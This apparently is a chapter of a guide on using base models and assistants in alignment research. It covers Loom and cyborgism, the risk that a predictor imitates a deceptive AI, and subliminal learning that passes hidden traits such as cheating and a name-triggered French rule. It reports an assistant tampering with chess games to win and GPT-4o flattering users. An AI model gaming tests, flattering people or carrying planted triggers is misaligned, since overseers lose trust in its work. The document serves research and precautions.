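Selection has a much stronger effect when someone guides a text as the model writes it. Loom, a program for writing with base models, shows several possible continuations and lets the user choose one, go back, or explore another branch. If the user picks one of eight continuations at each of ten points, the finished text is one of about a billion possible texts. The user's choices largely determine how the text develops, even if the model wrote every word.

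Users of a base model can easily forget that choosing among its continuations improves the output. One early user of GPT-3 built a tool that displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The stories soon became so much more insightful that the user was almost convinced OpenAI had secretly upgraded the model, but the improvement came from having more continuations to choose from.

Researchers can guard against cherry-picking by fixing the prompt and the number of samples in advance, and by publishing some randomly chosen outputs next to the striking ones. Hubinger and colleagues say that each sample was their first attempt to get the behaviour they wanted. They also removed an example that used a future date, because they concluded from further tests that the effect wasn't clearly real.

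### Steering a predictor instead of delegating to an agent

Some alignment researchers think the risks of base models are worth taking because the alternative is worse. Advocates of cyborgism, for example, wanted AI to speed up alignment research, but argued in 2023 that training it to work as an independent research assistant would help create the powerful agents they feared. They proposed that people instead work closely with a base model, using tools like Loom, and make all the decisions about direction themselves.

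The argument relies on the simulator view, in which a base model continues a scene without goals of its own. An agent's preferences can influence many small steps in its work, and the person who delegated the work can't see those preferences directly. A base model doesn't keep a text on one course, so the person has to direct it. Traits that make it a poor assistant then become useful. Its drift off topic produces unexpected ideas, and it can start afresh from any point.

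The advocates acknowledged that the plan might not help, since most of the evidence was anecdotal. One of them had used GPT-3 intensively for about six months and found that it contributed little directly to alignment research, although they learned a lot about how such models behave.

The plan could also produce agents by accident. Many changes that make a tool more useful also let it make more of the decisions. For instance, a missile becomes more accurate if it can steer itself. Researchers would be tempted to train a model to take over the steering of a base model, because records of people doing it would be good training data. Finally, the same tools could speed up research that makes AI more powerful, which the plan's advocates considered the weakest part of their case.

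Readers also raised the problem that nobody has a good test of whether the person or the model is in control. A model that writes every option influences the result even though a person makes each choice. Agents have become far more capable since 2023, so a researcher now gives up more by refusing to use them, but their greater capability doesn't make their preferences any easier to inspect.

### Could a predictor imitate a misaligned AI?

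Hubinger and colleagues also favour predictors, and consider careful prompting the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model. But they argue that even a base model without goals can be dangerous, depending on whose writing it predicts.

A prompt gives the model evidence about where a text came from. If the prompt begins a brilliant solution to a famous problem, a good predictor has to consider who could have written one. By Bayes' rule,

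P(AI author | text) / P(human author | text) = [P(AI) / P(human)] · [P(text | AI) / P(text | human)]

Suppose AIs write 1% of research papers, and an AI's paper is 1,000 times as likely as a human's to contain a full solution to the alignment problem. If a paper does contain one, the odds are about 10 to 1 (91%) that an AI wrote it. If one in ten such AIs is deceptive, a base model predicting such a paper should imitate a deceptive AI about 9% of the time. For an ordinary paper that either could have written, the chance that an AI wrote it stays at 1%.

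A base model asked for exceptionally good alignment research may predict what a superintelligent AI would write, and that AI could be hostile. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with chess, where an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from two great human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. The model could be unsafe even if it isn't superintelligent, just as a person of ordinary ability would be an unsafe adviser if they were trying hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

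Asking a base model for text from the future raises the risk that it will imitate a misaligned AI, because the future may contain more powerful AIs. This makes the method most dangerous when misaligned AIs are likely to exist, which is also when people most need it. If such AIs are unlikely, the world was probably going to be safe anyway. Asking for text about a sudden breakthrough in the present carries the same risk, because such a breakthrough is so unlikely that a hidden AI might be the best explanation for it.

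The proposed remedy is to prompt the model for work by humans in a world without advanced AI. Developers could make such prompts more convincing by labelling training documents with their true dates and web addresses. A prompt could then specify a trustworthy source, though the model might still assign some probability to the label being false.

Hubinger and colleagues' own evidence is suggestive at best. When text-davinci-002 wrote an article about the future of AI, it ended the article by stating that an AI writer had written it. But this was a tuned model, and when they asked for the author's name at the start of the article, it gave a human-sounding one, Sophia. The same model often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, but classified some of them as authentic when the date was changed to 2100. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models of that time wrote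 what someone in the present might write while pretending to be from the future, rather than really predicting the future.

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a base model trained on ordinary web text often chose the misaligned option when told that it was an AI assistant. A base model that imitates an AI may well imitate a badly behaved one. However, the experiments don't show that asking a base model for excellent research makes it imitate an AI in the first place. Researchers could test this by having a base model continue papers of increasing quality and measuring how much probability it gives to an AI author.

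The argument also raises a problem for cyborgism. A person who keeps choosing the most impressive continuation gives the model the same kind of evidence as a prompt that asks for brilliant work. After fifty such choices, the text may look like something no human would have written. The person reads every line and should catch crude mistakes, but might miss a clever argument designed to mislead.

This risk seems small for most alignment uses of base models. Ordinary people write complaints to customer-service agents and answers to surveys, so the model is unlikely to predict an unusual author for them. The risk is more serious when someone asks a very strong base model for research beyond human ability and then acts on the result without being able to check it.

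### The assistant's own risks

Assistants pose other risks in the same work, such as cheating. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) had the assistant Qwen3.6-27B play chess against a program it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. It tried to tamper in 10.9% of games. An assistant that writes and runs experiments could tamper with a test in a similar way, while a base model that only supplies text has fewer opportunities to tamper.

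An assistant may also flatter a researcher by praising a weak idea. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people outside the company found it excessively sycophantic and willing to encourage self-harm. A base model has no particular user to please, but it will readily continue a conversation in which one character flatters another.

Assistants also show more signs of recognizing a test than base models do, as Heidari and colleagues found with Olmo 3. This matters most when the assistant is being tested, but an assistant that treats everything as an evaluation may also write unrealistic test material for other models.

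Base models and assistants therefore need different checks. A base model's errors vary widely from sample to sample, so a researcher can often spot them by drawing more samples. An assistant may flatter in nearly every sample, so drawing more won't reveal the problem without something to compare them with. But a researcher can measure an assistant's habits once and expect them to recur, while a base model may behave quite differently with the next prompt.

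### Can generated data pass on hidden traits?

Much of the text that base models write ends up as training data, and filtering may not remove everything harmful from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. They told one model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned another model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too.

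The effect passed between models with the same origin, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its internal activity, which slightly changes even the numbers it writes. A student learns to predict those numbers better by shifting its own activity in the same direction. Directions taken from one model reduce the loss most reliably on that model's own text, so this shift improves predictions less for a student from another family.

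Dubiński and colleagues found that more worrying traits can spread in this way. They steered a teacher so that it tried to cheat in every chess game, had it write number sequences, and trained students on them. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher, or from teachers steered in random directions, did so in at most 7.3%.

In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on number sequences the teacher generated, a student answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the prompts with a man's name. An ordinary test of the student could easily miss such a rule.

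There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, training a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only if the student saw the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, 12.9% of answers mentioned wolves.

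The students in *Beyond Owls* also learned through LoRA, so its results don't answer this objection. In the cheating tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which contain much more information than saved text. But ordinary text was enough in a letter-counting test, where a student improved from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Even if the problem occurs only with LoRA, it could affect many projects because LoRA is very common.

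Using a different model family for the student reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the teacher's data cover a broad range of requests. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a similar finding for data in ordinary language. Data from a base model are often both broad and in ordinary language.

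These experiments used tuned models, so they don't show what an untuned base model would pass on. The most direct parallel is a base model prompted to play a character. If a hostile or dishonest character writes test prompts for an assistant, training a model from the same family on those prompts would closely resemble Cloud and colleagues' method.

A base model with no unusual traits could also affect its own assistant if its data are used to train that assistant, as in Zhu and colleagues' method of drafting data with the base model and refining them with the assistant. The two models differ mainly in post-training, so the data might pull the assistant back toward its untuned behaviour, though this is a guess. Even if it is wrong, it is worth testing the assistant again after training, because Tse and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken an assistant's safeguards.

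### Sensible precautions

Someone sampling poems from a small open model on a laptop needs few precautions. More precautions are appropriate when the model is stronger, when its output is used to train models, or when other people will read a lot of that output.

A base model shouldn't have tools, passwords or access to live systems. When it continues a record of somebody working at a computer, it may write a command that deletes files, because some of those records contain such commands. The command is harmless unless a program runs it. If an experiment needs tools, they should run on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. Researchers should also check that outsiders can't reach the model. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan that found 175,000 publicly accessible computers running open models, nearly half of them set up to let the model use tools.

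Before reusing generated text, a researcher should filter it for personal details, abuse and dangerous instructions. Filters do little to prevent misuse of open models, since a malicious user can switch them off, but they work well for a laboratory that wants them. The unfiltered samples are worth keeping under restricted access, because filtering changes the distribution the researcher may be trying to measure.

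Filtering for content can't stop subliminal learning, since the number sequences didn't mention the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detects and blocks the transfer of hidden traits, and tests it on eight kinds of fine-tuning data, all of which carried such traits. A simpler check is to train a second student on the same prompts, with answers from a model that lacks the suspected trait, and compare the two students. This check works only if the researcher has some idea which trait to look for.

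Good records help with nearly all of these problems. They should include the exact model and checkpoint, the full prompt, the sampling settings, and every output, including discarded ones. Someone else can then find out how rare a striking sample was, or trace a tuned model's strange behavior back to the data that caused it.

Raters may see disturbing material, so they should be warned in advance and allowed to skip it or stop. Automatic screening can reduce how much of it they see. People who write with a base model for long sessions can also become absorbed in the story, and some describe losing sleep and feeling hurt by what a character wrote. One experienced user found that seeing several continuations side by side helped, because it reminded them that the character could just as easily have written something else.
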